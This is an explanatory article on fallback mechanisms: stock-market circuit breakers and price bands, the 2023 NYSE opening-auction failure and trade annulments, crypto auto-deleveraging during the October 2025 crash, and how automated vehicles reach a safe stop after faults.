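In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the Flash Crash did not reach it. The S&P 500, which today's rule uses, was 8.58% below its previous close at the worst point, according to slides by the SEC (2010), so today's rule would have stopped share trading for 15 minutes. That might have prevented the one-cent trades, but it would also have closed the market while the E-mini was recovering after a five-second pause.

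### The record: 2015, 2016 and 2020

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after falls in China, and the exchanges declared more than a thousand LULD pauses. Many were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs). The price of an ETF normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of those shares had opened late or were also paused, so the firms could not tell what the funds were worth. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, while the index fell by little more than 5%.

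Pausing one stock therefore took away information that traders needed to price others, and the wrong prices that followed led to more pauses. The bands are also weakest early in the day because, until there are five minutes of trades to average, the reference price is only the opening price or the midpoint of the first quotes. SEC staff found that a large share of limit states and pauses occur at the start of the trading day. Their data also suggested that the bands had not reduced the number of clearly erroneous trades, although they were introduced partly to prevent them.

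The exchanges are more positive. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), an application to the SEC, cites SEC studies and data from the plan's trial period as evidence that the plan has reduced price swings. The two findings are compatible, because price bands can steady prices without reducing the number of mistakes. But the exchanges run the plan, so their judgement of it is not independent.

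China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator then suspended the breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, an academic study of the two days, concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

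The small gap between the thresholds probably mattered. When trading resumed after the 5% halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to do it immediately. In the US, the second threshold is 6 points beyond the first, and reaching it only halts trading for another 15 minutes.

The US breaker had its main test in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. It stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time at the 7% threshold, and on three of the four days within six minutes of the opening. The index did not go on to trigger a halt at 13% on any of those days. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

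A halt also had less to correct in 2020. In 2010 prices had fallen mostly because buyers were missing, and prices recovered within minutes. In 2020 investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a 15-minute wait could not change that. In an MIT Sloan article, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, questioned whether the market needed to be stopped so often during such a shock.

### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

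Chen worries that traders, who know where the thresholds are, may sell when they expect a halt and so make it more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Borrowing is one reason investors sell before a halt. Suppose an investor has $100 and borrows $400 to buy shares worth $500. While the market is open, she can limit her losses by selling shares as the price falls, but she can't sell during a halt. If the shares are worth 20% less when trading resumes, she has lost all of her own money. If she sells $300 worth before the halt, she loses only $40 from the same fall. Other investors with borrowed money have the same incentive to sell early, and it grows stronger as the index approaches the threshold.

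Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market mathematically with and without a circuit breaker. As the market with a breaker approaches the threshold, trading surges, prices become much more volatile, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that having a breaker tends to lower share prices and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. The monitor therefore changes the probability of the event it is meant to detect, which the simple cost formula does not account for.

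This does not show that breakers are a bad idea. Chen and colleagues note that, in the model, a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. The model also focuses on people who trade with one another to share risk, whereas the main benefit in 2010 was time to check whether prices were real.

The evidence from actual markets is mixed. Chen and his co-authors report that market data support the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines stocks that reached their price ceilings, the highest prices allowed that day, during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong once the market index was within 3% of the breaker's threshold. But the sample was small, and because the stocks were rising, the result is only indirect evidence about panic selling.

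It is also hard to separate the threshold's effect from the crash itself. A fall can speed up for many reasons, and an index that drops by 7% has to pass 6% on the way, whether or not there is a breaker. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) reviews the large literature on the question. Some studies of price limits on single stocks have found no acceleration. The events in China look like a magnet effect and those of March 2020 mostly do not, at least at the 13% threshold, but the two markets differ in many other ways. For example, individual investors dominate trading in China.

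If the effect is real, a different trigger might reduce it. The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level, and finds that this would weaken the pull. Traders would then have no known price to race towards, but a drawback is that they would find it harder to predict when they might be unable to trade.

### Trading through the night

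The US rules are now changing because the market will be open longer. On 10 April 2026 the SEC allowed Nasdaq to extend trading from 16 to 23 hours a day, five days a week. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026) attributes the extension to demand from investors in other time zones and competition from digital-asset markets that never close. Walia's *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (2026) reports that five exchanges have conditional approval for a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The scheduled start is 6 December 2026.

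Fewer people trade at night, so a single order can move a price further. In August 2026 the SEC approved temporary price bands for these hours. They use two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and rises to $54 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $40 and $64.80. The bands stay fixed until morning.

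The price bands offer little protection for cheap stocks. Each band must be at least $3 from the reference price if the stock closed at $1 or more, so a stock that closed at $5 and stayed there could then fall to $2, a 60% drop, or rise to $8 without leaving its bands. The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, but this minimum allows much more than minor fluctuations.

The larger change is that reaching a band at night will not automatically pause trading. Trading will continue, but still only at prices inside the bands. The listing exchange can halt a stock if, for instance, orders keep arriving outside the bands, but the stock then stays halted for the rest of the session. This makes sense if a pause works by giving buyers time to return. In mid-afternoon they may need five seconds, but at 2 a.m. many will not return until morning. However, owners of a halted stock may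 be unable to sell it for several hours.

The new sessions also remove one factor that contributed to the Flash Crash. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) explains that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will generally accept only limit orders overnight. A limit order states the worst price the customer will accept, so a customer cannot sell for one cent by accident. The exchanges plan to collect data on the night sessions and then propose permanent rules, probably with moving bands like those used in the daytime.

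None of these measures was a response to AI. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund called on authorities and exchanges to revisit circuit breakers because AI-driven trading might make sudden crashes more likely. The SEC justified the overnight bands by citing the shortage of buyers and sellers at night, and its order does not mention AI. ESMA's 2026 guidance discusses learned models but deals mainly with controls inside trading firms.

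Existing price bands and firms' own order limits apply to learned models without any change. The harder problem is that models trained on similar data might all stop buying at the same moment, as the firms' much simpler programs did in 2010. Price bands would prevent the one-cent trades, and a pause would give people time to step in, but neither can make anyone buy. Berman said in 2010 that bands treat the symptom, erratic prices, but not necessarily the cause.

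## Unwinding trades: New York Stock Exchange, 2023

A halt stops new trades but does not reverse completed ones. Traders use "unwinding" for two remedies. An exchange can annul a trade so that neither side owes the other anything, which requires an authority that both sides must obey. Alternatively, whoever holds an unwanted position can close it by trading in the opposite direction. This ends the risk but does not recover the loss, and it requires a willing counterparty, which is hard to find in a crash.

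### The morning without auctions

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) normally opens each of its stocks with an auction at 9:30 a.m. On 24 January 2023 it skipped the auction in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. ExxonMobil, McDonald's and Walmart were among the stocks affected, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fined 9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026).

In a statement that appears in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), NYSE blamed a manual error involving its backup system. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) gives the details, and NYSE accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The software was conventional, with no learned model in control.

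On the evening of 23 January, staff started the backup trading system for maintenance. They later tried to shut it down but ran the commands on the main system, which was already off. An automatic check of the backup at about 11 p.m. failed both because the maintenance was unfinished and because the backup was still running. Staff knew about the maintenance and assumed that this harmless cause explained the failure, so they marked the check as passed and missed the dangerous cause.

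At about 1 a.m. both systems tried to connect to the national feed that combines quotes from all US exchanges. The backup connected first for 2,824 securities and sent quotes left over from the maintenance, each with a price and quantity of zero. NYSE's software treated any NYSE quote on the feed as a sign that the stock's opening auction had already happened.

Staff noticed that both systems were on. At 1:48 a.m. they shut down the backup and restarted the main system. The restart erased the false information, but the main system then reloaded it from another NYSE program that had stored the zero quotes. By about 3:33 a.m. staff believed the problem was over.

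At 9:30 the main system went straight to ordinary trading in the 2,824 securities. It cancelled orders meant only for the auction and matched whatever remained, so some first prices were far from prices elsewhere in the market. One company's share price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds.

The price bands did not correct this, because they take their first reference price from the opening trade. In 84 stocks that trade was so far off that the bands soon triggered pauses. Staff confirmed that quotes had stayed at the bands for 15 seconds, so the pauses looked valid, but they did not find out why the bands were in the wrong place. NYSE monitored whether each stock was open, but not whether an auction had opened it. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were operational. Staff did not discover that auctions were missing until about 10:09.

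### Which trades the exchange annulled

US exchanges may annul a trade that is "clearly erroneous", which in practice usually means that its price was too far from a reference price, normally the price of the previous sale. The standard thresholds in main trading hours are 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% above that. If the last sale was at $40, the exchange can annul a trade at $37, which is 7.5% away. A trade at $38.50 is less than 4% away and stands, even if the seller typed the order by mistake.

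Exchange rule text on the SEC's website requires requests for review to be made within 30 minutes of the trade. A request must include the trade's time, price and size, and the reason for thinking it was an error. The exchange tells the other party, and one of its officers decides the request. NYSE's rules for a sister exchange allow up to 60 minutes if the order came through another market.

On 24 January, anyone who traded just after 9:30 had until about 10:00 to request a review, but NYSE did not discover the missing auctions until 10:09 and had already told the market that everything was working. NYSE therefore used its power to review trades without waiting for requests.

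NYSE annulled about 4,341 trades in 251 stocks. To be annulled, a trade had to have taken place after 9:30 but before NYSE received the stock's price bands, at a price further from the reference price than the bands' usual percentage. If the reference price was $100 and the percentage was 5%, NYSE would annul a trade at $94 but not one at $96. BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE says certain orders will be canceled after system issue* (2023) reported that the exchange also published the price range for each stock, so traders could check their trades against it.

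The timing condition fits a broader 2022 proposal by exchanges to limit reviews of trades during main trading hours, because price bands already gave similar protection (Federal Register, 2022). Canceling trades then matters mostly when the bands are missing, as they were in the first moments of that morning.

NYSE also marked about 1,369 trades in the 84 paused stocks as aberrant. This label keeps a trade's price out of the day's official high and low but does not cancel the trade.

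These steps did not undo all the effects. Price falls of 10% or more had triggered short-selling restrictions in 81 stocks, and customers whose auction orders the system had cancelled had missed the opening price. NYSE paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that claimed trading losses, and the SEC fined it $9 million in 2026.

NYSE now monitors whether each auction has run. Staff need a second person's approval before they can mark a failed check as passed, and a separate check at start-up confirms that the backup is off. The main system also keeps its own record of auctions, so a stray quote can no longer make it skip an auction.

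### After the Flash Crash and after Knight

The exchanges made a much rougher decision after the Flash Crash. They set the cut-off for annulling trades at a 60% move in price, a figure chosen after the event. The annulments returned shares to people who had sold them for a cent.

The decision could also hurt traders who had bought when hardly anyone else would. Suppose a stock fell from $40 to $15 and then recovered. A trader bought 1,000 shares at $15 and sold them at $38 a few minutes later, making $23,000. The exchanges annulled the purchase because it was 62.5% below the earlier price, but they let the sale stand because it was 5% below. The trader had now sold 1,000 shares without owning any, and would lose $3,000 by buying them back at $41 the next morning. Another trader who bought 1,000 shares at $16.40, 59% below the earlier price, and sold them at $38 kept a profit of $21,600.

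In June 2010, the exchanges proposed a fixed threshold for events that affected 20 or more securities. They would annul all trades at least 30% away from the reference price (Federal Register, 2010).

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 tested this approach. NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%. The other trades stood, and Knight bore the loss. Investors who had got unusually good prices from Knight kept them, and most of those who had traded at poor prices because of its orders could not undo their trades either.

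The results differ because most of Knight's prices were plausible, even though its orders were mistakes. Annulling all of its trades would have changed the holdings of everyone who had traded with Knight, many of whom had no reason to suspect an error. It would also have shifted the loss away from Knight, which had failed to test its software.

Annulling a trade is easier to justify when neither side intended to trade at that price, as with the one-cent trades of 2010. If such a trade stands, the market maker gets a windfall from a quote it posted only as a placeholder, at the expense of a customer who didn't think the company was worthless.

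The main objection to annulling trades is that it discourages people from buying in a crash. If the trader who bought at $15 had expected a 50% chance of annulment, the expected gain would have fallen from $23,000 to $10,000. Firms withdrew from the market during the Flash Crash partly because they feared that one of two offsetting trades would be annulled while the other stood.

Knowing the threshold in advance removes much of this fear. Under a 30% rule, anyone who bought Procter & Gamble at the 23% discount would have known that the purchase would stand. But traders would still have no reason to buy at a 35% discount, when buyers may be needed more.

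Cancelling trades is harder to defend when the prices were extreme but real. In March 2022 the price of nickel rose so fast that it threatened to exhaust the London Metal Exchange's reserves for covering defaults. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades that had already gone through. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal challenges and lasting damage to confidence in the market that followed.

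### Closing positions by force

Crypto exchanges are less able to revisit trades later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of their customers trade under pseudonyms and can withdraw their money at any hour. When traders lose more than they can pay, these exchanges close positions immediately under a published rule.

Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Both long traders, who gain when the price rises, and short traders, who gain when it falls, put up collateral worth only a fraction of their position. Leverage is the size of the position divided by the trader's own money.

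Suppose a coin costs $100. Ana puts up $1,000 and takes a long position in 100 coins, worth $10,000, while Ben takes the opposite short position. A fall to $90 would wipe out Ana's $1,000, so the exchange tries to liquidate her position at $91, which means closing it by selling it to somebody else. In a crash, the best price on offer may be $88, and selling there would lose $1,200, which is $200 more than Ana has.

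The exchange's insurance fund normally covers such a gap. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes the positions of winning traders, which is called auto-deleveraging. It closes Ana's position against Ben's at $90, the price at which she has nothing left. Ben makes a profit of $1,000 instead of the $1,200 he had at the market price, and the $200 difference covers the gap.

Ben has also lost his position. If the price keeps falling to $80, he misses a profit that would have reached $2,000, but if it recovers to $98, he is better off, because his profit would have shrunk to $200. If he held the short position to hedge coins he owned, those coins are now unhedged. This leaves him with an unintended risk, much like that of the trader whose purchase the exchanges annulled in 2010.

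An exchange with many winning traders has to choose whose positions to close. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, reports that well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that rank accounts by a fixed formula, percentage profit multiplied by leverage, rather than by a learned model. An account with a 50% profit and leverage of 10 scores 5, so it comes before one with an 80% profit and leverage of 2, which scores 1.6. The exchange closes positions in ranked order, each one completely before it starts on the next.

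### October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with new tariffs and crypto prices collapsed. Weiss and Schwartz (2026), writing in Fortune, put the leveraged positions wiped out that day at more than $19 billion. Several exchanges resorted to auto-deleveraging, but researchers know most about Hyperliquid because its records are public. The largest coins fell by roughly 10% to 20% there, and several smaller ones fell by more than half. The exchange liquidated about $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. According to its log, it forcibly closed winning positions 34,983 times that day, across 19,337 accounts.

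Chitra estimates that the losing accounts were about $100 million short and that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from the winners than it needed. The range reflects uncertainty about what the closed positions were worth in such a market. Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report* gave a much larger figure. An earlier version of Chitra's paper applied the losses to traders' collateral as well as their profits, which he corrected after criticism.

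Jeff Yan, Hyperliquid's co-founder, rejected the analysis. According to Protos, he argued that the forced closures made users hundreds of millions of dollars overall by closing short positions at favourable prices. Campbell and colleagues cite a separate analysis, which shares an author with their paper. It also found the closures profitable in hindsight because they happened near the lowest prices.

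Yan and Chitra could both be right. Ben gives up $200 when the exchange closes his position at $90, but if the price is back at $98 an hour later, he is better off than if he had kept it. Hyperliquid could not know that prices would recover, though. If they had kept falling, the closures would have cost the winners far more, so the recovery is weak evidence that the rule was a good one.

Chitra and colleagues divided the episode into 16 rounds of auto-deleveraging and replayed it with other rules. Taking the same share of profit from every winner worked much better than Hyperliquid's ranking, as did an algorithm that adjusted the amounts after each round. The best rule cut the excess to about $3 million. But the replay used the original prices, so it could not capture how traders might have reacted to a different rule.

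A Blockworks newsletter from that month quoted a complaint that even a trader with leverage of 1.2 could lose a whole position. Campbell and colleagues found that Hyperliquid tended to close affected accounts completely, with little regard for leverage. They propose reducing the most leveraged accounts first, and only until their leverage matches that of the next most leveraged accounts.

Suppose two winning traders each have $1,000 of their own money and hold short positions of $10,000 and $5,000. The exchange has to close $7,000. Under this proposal, it closes $6,000 of the larger position and $1,000 of the smaller, leaving each trader with a $4,000 position and leverage of 4. A ranking that put the larger position first would take all $7,000 from it and leave the other trader with leverage of 5, making that trader more likely to run out of money if the price jumped back up.

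For the first large wave of closures on 10 October, a version of this rule achieved about 90% of the reduction in expected losses that the researchers' best allocation achieved, and Hyperliquid's actual choices achieved about 33%. But the expected losses in the researchers' model were close, at about $538 million with Hyperliquid's choices, $532 million with the simple rule and $531 million with the best allocation. The simple rule took under four seconds to compute and the best allocation took about 32 hours, so of the two, an exchange could use only the simple rule during a crash.

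### When undoing works

To annul trades, an exchange needs a complete record of what happened. NYSE knew when each trade had taken place and when each stock's price bands had arrived, so it could use a rule that others could check to choose which trades to annul. Knight's position reports were unreliable on the morning it failed, so nobody could have identified the right trades to annul from those reports alone.

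The decision also has to come quickly, because within minutes a buyer may have resold the shares, hedged them or borrowed against them. An exchange can cancel only trades in its own market, so a resale elsewhere stands unless the other exchange cancels it too. After the Flash Crash, traders didn't learn which of their trades would stand until the market had closed, too late to adjust their positions in that day's main session.

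If many people have already relied on a trade, compensation usually does less damage than annulment. The trade stands, nobody ends up with an unintended position, and whoever caused the error pays for the losses. NYSE could pay the claims that remained after its annulments because it was clearly at fault and had the money. On Hyperliquid, the traders who owed the money had none left, so the exchange took it from traders who had profited.

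## Slowing down and pulling over: the rules and the planning

A stopped car still takes up space on the road, so designers of automated vehicles have to decide where and how quickly a vehicle will stop after an alarm. The vehicle often has to make that stop with part of it broken.

Driverless vehicles generally use learned models to recognise what is around them. The stopping rules and safety checks in this section mostly use conventional calculations, although many of them depend on what the learned models detect.

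### Who has to stop the vehicle

The usual terms come from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings the vehicle to that condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

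Despite its name, a minimal risk condition is defined as one that reduces risk, not one that minimises it. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, at first described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later BSI changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which is close to SAE's wording. The newer definition is easier to defend because an engineer can argue that stopping is safer than driving on with a fault, but can hardly prove that no other state would be safer.

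The levels of driving automation in SAE J3016 determine who performs the fallback. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to perform the fallback by taking over when alerted. Some level 3 systems may be able to stop the car if nobody responds, but J3016 does not require this. At level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, because the passengers may be asleep or the vehicle may be empty.

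### From braking hard to driving on

The possible responses differ in how much of the vehicle still has to work:

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | Brakes | Vehicles behind may hit the car, or it may skid |
| Brake gently in the lane | Brakes with adjustable force, and some knowledge of nearby traffic | The car ends up blocking a lane |
| Pull on to the shoulder | Also steering, and sensors to the front, side and rear | The car has to cross other traffic |
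| Drive on slowly to a safer place | Nearly the whole driving system, perhaps for minutes | A second fault, or a collision with faster traffic |

Suppose a car at 130 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), close to the limit on a dry road. The driver behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. That driver covers 54 metres before braking, so anyone following more closely will hit the car. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead and the driver behind still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap needed is only about 9 metres.

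Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, give several more reasons not to brake as hard as possible. Hard braking can injure passengers or make the tyres slide, which may lengthen the stop. It may also leave the car on a railway crossing that it could have cleared. They still consider full braking typically safest in slow city traffic on a dry road.

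Their own design brings the car to a suitable stop even if all its electrics fail, for instance after a lightning strike. While the electronics work, a planning unit predicts the surrounding traffic and calculates how hard the car should brake if everything fails within the next quarter of a second or less. It sets a valve accordingly, then repeats the calculation. A separate signal confirms that the electronics are running. If the signal stops, stored hydraulic pressure flows through the valve to the brakes, and a lock lightly holds the steering wheel in its last position.

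In one simulated example, a car is joining a motorway at about 60 km/h with another car behind it. Full braking could cause a rear-end collision, so the planner chooses a gentler brake setting that still stops the car before it enters the motorway. The calculation takes about 30 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. The group tested the system in simulation and on closed roads. After the failure, the system cannot change the brake pressure, even if somebody steps into the road before the car stops.

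To reach the shoulder, a car also needs current information about the traffic around it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that drive a car on motorways while a person remains available. It allows a lane change only if the car can sense traffic in front, beside and behind, no fault limits its ability to change lanes safely, and there is a gap in the next lane or one is expected to open.

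The regulation's figures also make it possible to calculate how far behind the car must be able to see. If its sensors detect nobody in the next lane, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching from the limit of their range at up to 160 km/h. Moving over should not make that vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s² or come too close. If the car keeps a steady speed v and the other vehicle is faster by Δv, the gap has to be at least

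Δv × 0.4 + Δv² ÷ (2 × 3.7) + v × 0.5

with speeds in metres per second. The first term covers the 0.4 seconds before the other driver brakes, the second the braking itself, and the third a remaining gap of half a second, which is the figure for moving into a slower lane.

Slowing down after a fault can prevent a car from leaving its lane. A car in the middle lane has to cross the slow lane to reach the shoulder. At 100 km/h it needs about 58 clear metres behind it, but at 60 km/h it needs about 124. If dirt has cut the range of its rear sensors to 100 metres, it can change lanes at 100 km/h but not at 60.

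Driving on is the most demanding response, because the vehicle must keep recognising traffic and controlling its speed for longer, and its designers need good grounds to think the fault will not get worse. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022), the self-driving lorry company's own account, lists both driving on at reduced speed and pulling on to the shoulder among its lorries' responses.

In one of Aurora's tests on Texas highways, a person in the lorry cut off data from the front centre lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system identified the missing sensor and classified its loss as a possible critical risk. It switched on the hazard lights, slowed down, found a wide enough shoulder and stopped there. The lorry could do this because its other sensors, steering and computers were still working. A fault that also disabled the steering would have left it only the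 options in the first two rows of the table.

### The timetable in Regulation 157

The original version of Regulation 157 limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may go above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

When the system can no longer continue, it signals the driver to take over. The signal must include a light and either a sound or a physical warning, such as a vibration. Within 4 seconds, the system must make the warning more insistent and, if the car is still moving, include a physical one. Meanwhile it keeps driving and may slow down.

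If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except for very brief jolts to get the driver's attention. It must switch on the hazard lights at the start and replace them with the indicator during a lane change. It should stop where doing so reduces risk most, which may be the shoulder, the slowest lane or its current lane.

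From 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 36.1 ÷ 4 = 9 seconds and covers 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres. If it holds its speed for the 10 seconds before braking, it travels another 361 metres. The whole sequence takes 19 seconds and 524 metres, so a request prompted by the approaching end of the motorway has to come at least that far before the motorway ends.

Stopping can take much longer if the driver falls asleep. The system monitors signs such as blinking and head movements, but it may look back over as much as 30 seconds before deciding that the driver is unavailable. It can then give a warning for up to 15 seconds before making the formal request. With the 10-second wait and 9 seconds of braking, the car could take just over a minute to stop, travelling about 2.1 kilometres in that time.

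This is less alarming than it sounds because the car still works, so it can keep its distance and stay in its lane while it tries to wake the driver. If there is a severe fault, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately and exceed 4 m/s². The regulation allows for the possibility that a system with such a fault can no longer meet the requirements, but the system should still aim to let the driver take over safely. The most exact numbers therefore apply when the driver is unresponsive but the car is working, and the manufacturer has much more discretion when the car is damaged.

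Once the car has stopped, it must not move off again without a person's input, and the hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off. The driver has to restart the engine before using the system again. These rules prevent a system with an unexplained fault from resuming the journey, but they also leave the car in the lane until the driver acts.

### The regulation for driverless vehicles

Under Regulation 157, a driver is always available to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. The two texts are UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Countries in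 the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The US, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this.

Sources differ on when the regulation takes effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an expected date about a month after adoption, while a UN official quoted by the Korea Herald expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185 because members of the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation.

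The new rules contain fewer fixed tests than Regulation 157. The drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The forum's experts revised the fallback requirements as late as spring 2026.

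The new texts call the end state a mitigated risk condition, a more modest name than minimal risk condition. The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or exactly what the end state should be. Under the proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a complete stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights, and its route to that stop should depend on the situation and on what the vehicle can still do.

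This flexibility suits driverless vehicles, which range from small delivery vans to heavy lorries and need different fallbacks. Vehicles could not follow a single rule to reach the shoulder on a city street that has no shoulder. But the flexibility leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement, and an assessor must decide whether the evidence supports that judgement. The same experts plan further amendments to both texts, and GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the latest date for final drafts.

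### Keeping a stop available

Even when a rule requires a safe stop, one may no longer be possible by the time a fault appears. To prevent this, Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, then both at the Technical University of Munich, developed a planning method that stores a stopping manoeuvre, which they call a fail-safe trajectory. They published the method in several papers between 2018 and 2020, building on work that Althoff had published with Silvia Magdici in 2016.

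At each short step, the planner proposes what the car should do next, such as keeping its speed or changing lanes. It then predicts every position that other road users could reach without breaking traffic law. Next, it searches for a stopping maneuver that begins at the end of the proposed step and avoids all of those positions. If it finds one, the car carries out the step and stores the new maneuver. If not, the car rejects the proposed step and uses the maneuver it stored last time.

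In a simplified example with invented figures, a car follows 27 metres behind a lorry, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The lorry may legally brake at any moment and needs 25 metres to stop. The car's planner works in half-second steps and stores stopping manoeuvres that brake at 5 m/s².

- **Keep the same speed.** The car travels 10 metres during the step and needs 40 more to stop, or 50 in total. The lorry's rear would come to rest 27 + 25 = 52 metres ahead, so the car stops with 2 metres to spare. The planner accepts the step.
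- **Speed up to 21 metres per second.** The car travels 10.25 metres during the step and then needs 44.1 to stop, or about 54.4 in total. It would hit the lorry, so the planner rejects the step.

Suppose the lorry brakes hard just as the car begins the first step. At the next step, the planner finds no acceptable way to continue at the same speed, so the car carries out the stop it has stored and doesn't need to work out a new plan during the emergency.

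A parked car has a safe stop available because it can stay where it is. It accepts a new step in its plan only if that step ends with another safe stop available, so it always has one. This is the same idea as the recovery region in Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, but the car has to recalculate the region constantly because other traffic keeps moving.

The method is usable because it predicts only legal movements. An oncoming car could physically swerve across the centre line at any moment, and a planner that had to allow for this would find no acceptable way to drive along an ordinary two-way road. The restriction also narrows the guarantee. The car should not cause a crash while others obey the law, but somebody who breaks the law can still hit it. The guarantee also holds only if the car has detected the other road users and brakes as well as its model predicts.

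Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review how the field has developed since in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. They distinguish reactive methods, which respond after the car detects a change, from proactive ones, which prepare for several possibilities beforehand. They find that designers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle reactively, while uncertainty about other drivers increasingly calls for proactive planning.

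When a car in the next lane might cut in, a reactive planner carries on and brakes if that car starts to move across. A proactive planner calculates two plans, one for each possibility. Both plans start with the same moves and diverge only when the planner can tell whether the other car is cutting in. Both must avoid a collision, even if a cut-in is unlikely, but the estimated probabilities can affect how much weight the planner gives to comfort and speed in each plan.

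Such a plan covers only a limited time, and a car that is safe for the next five seconds may be on course for a crash in the sixth. Proactive planners can guard against this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely, a condition much like Pek and Althoff's. The simplest such state is a stop somewhere nobody will hit the car.

Zheng and colleagues also note that a planner that prepares for the worst in every direction may find no acceptable movement, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. A driverless car that freezes at a busy junction obstructs other road users, even if it has calculated that stopping is safe.

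The review found formal proofs mainly for physical hazards, such as a car cutting in. For unfamiliar objects and scenes, designers still rely heavily on testing.

Kodiak, another developer of driverless lorries, uses a simpler version of the stored stop. According to Duvallet's *Fallback*, the company's own account, the lorry's planner always prepares two trajectories, one for the journey and one for a controlled stop in a safe location. A separate computer, the controller, operates the steering and brakes, and each lorry is to carry two controllers. Software checks more than 1,000 safety-critical components, and when it detects a serious fault, the controller switches to the stopping trajectory it already has.

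The separation matters because the fault may have disabled the planner, and a controller that relied on it for a way to stop would get none or a bad one. But a stored plan for stopping becomes outdated as traffic moves, so it is most reliable if the lorry can still sense what is around it. Duvallet reports tests in simulation and on tracks, in which engineers cause faults near objects and on curves, but gives no results.

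### The objection to stopping in a lane

All these methods treat the problem as solved once the vehicle has stopped. But a car stopped in a live motorway lane depends on every approaching driver noticing it in time, so it may meet SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition and still be in serious danger.

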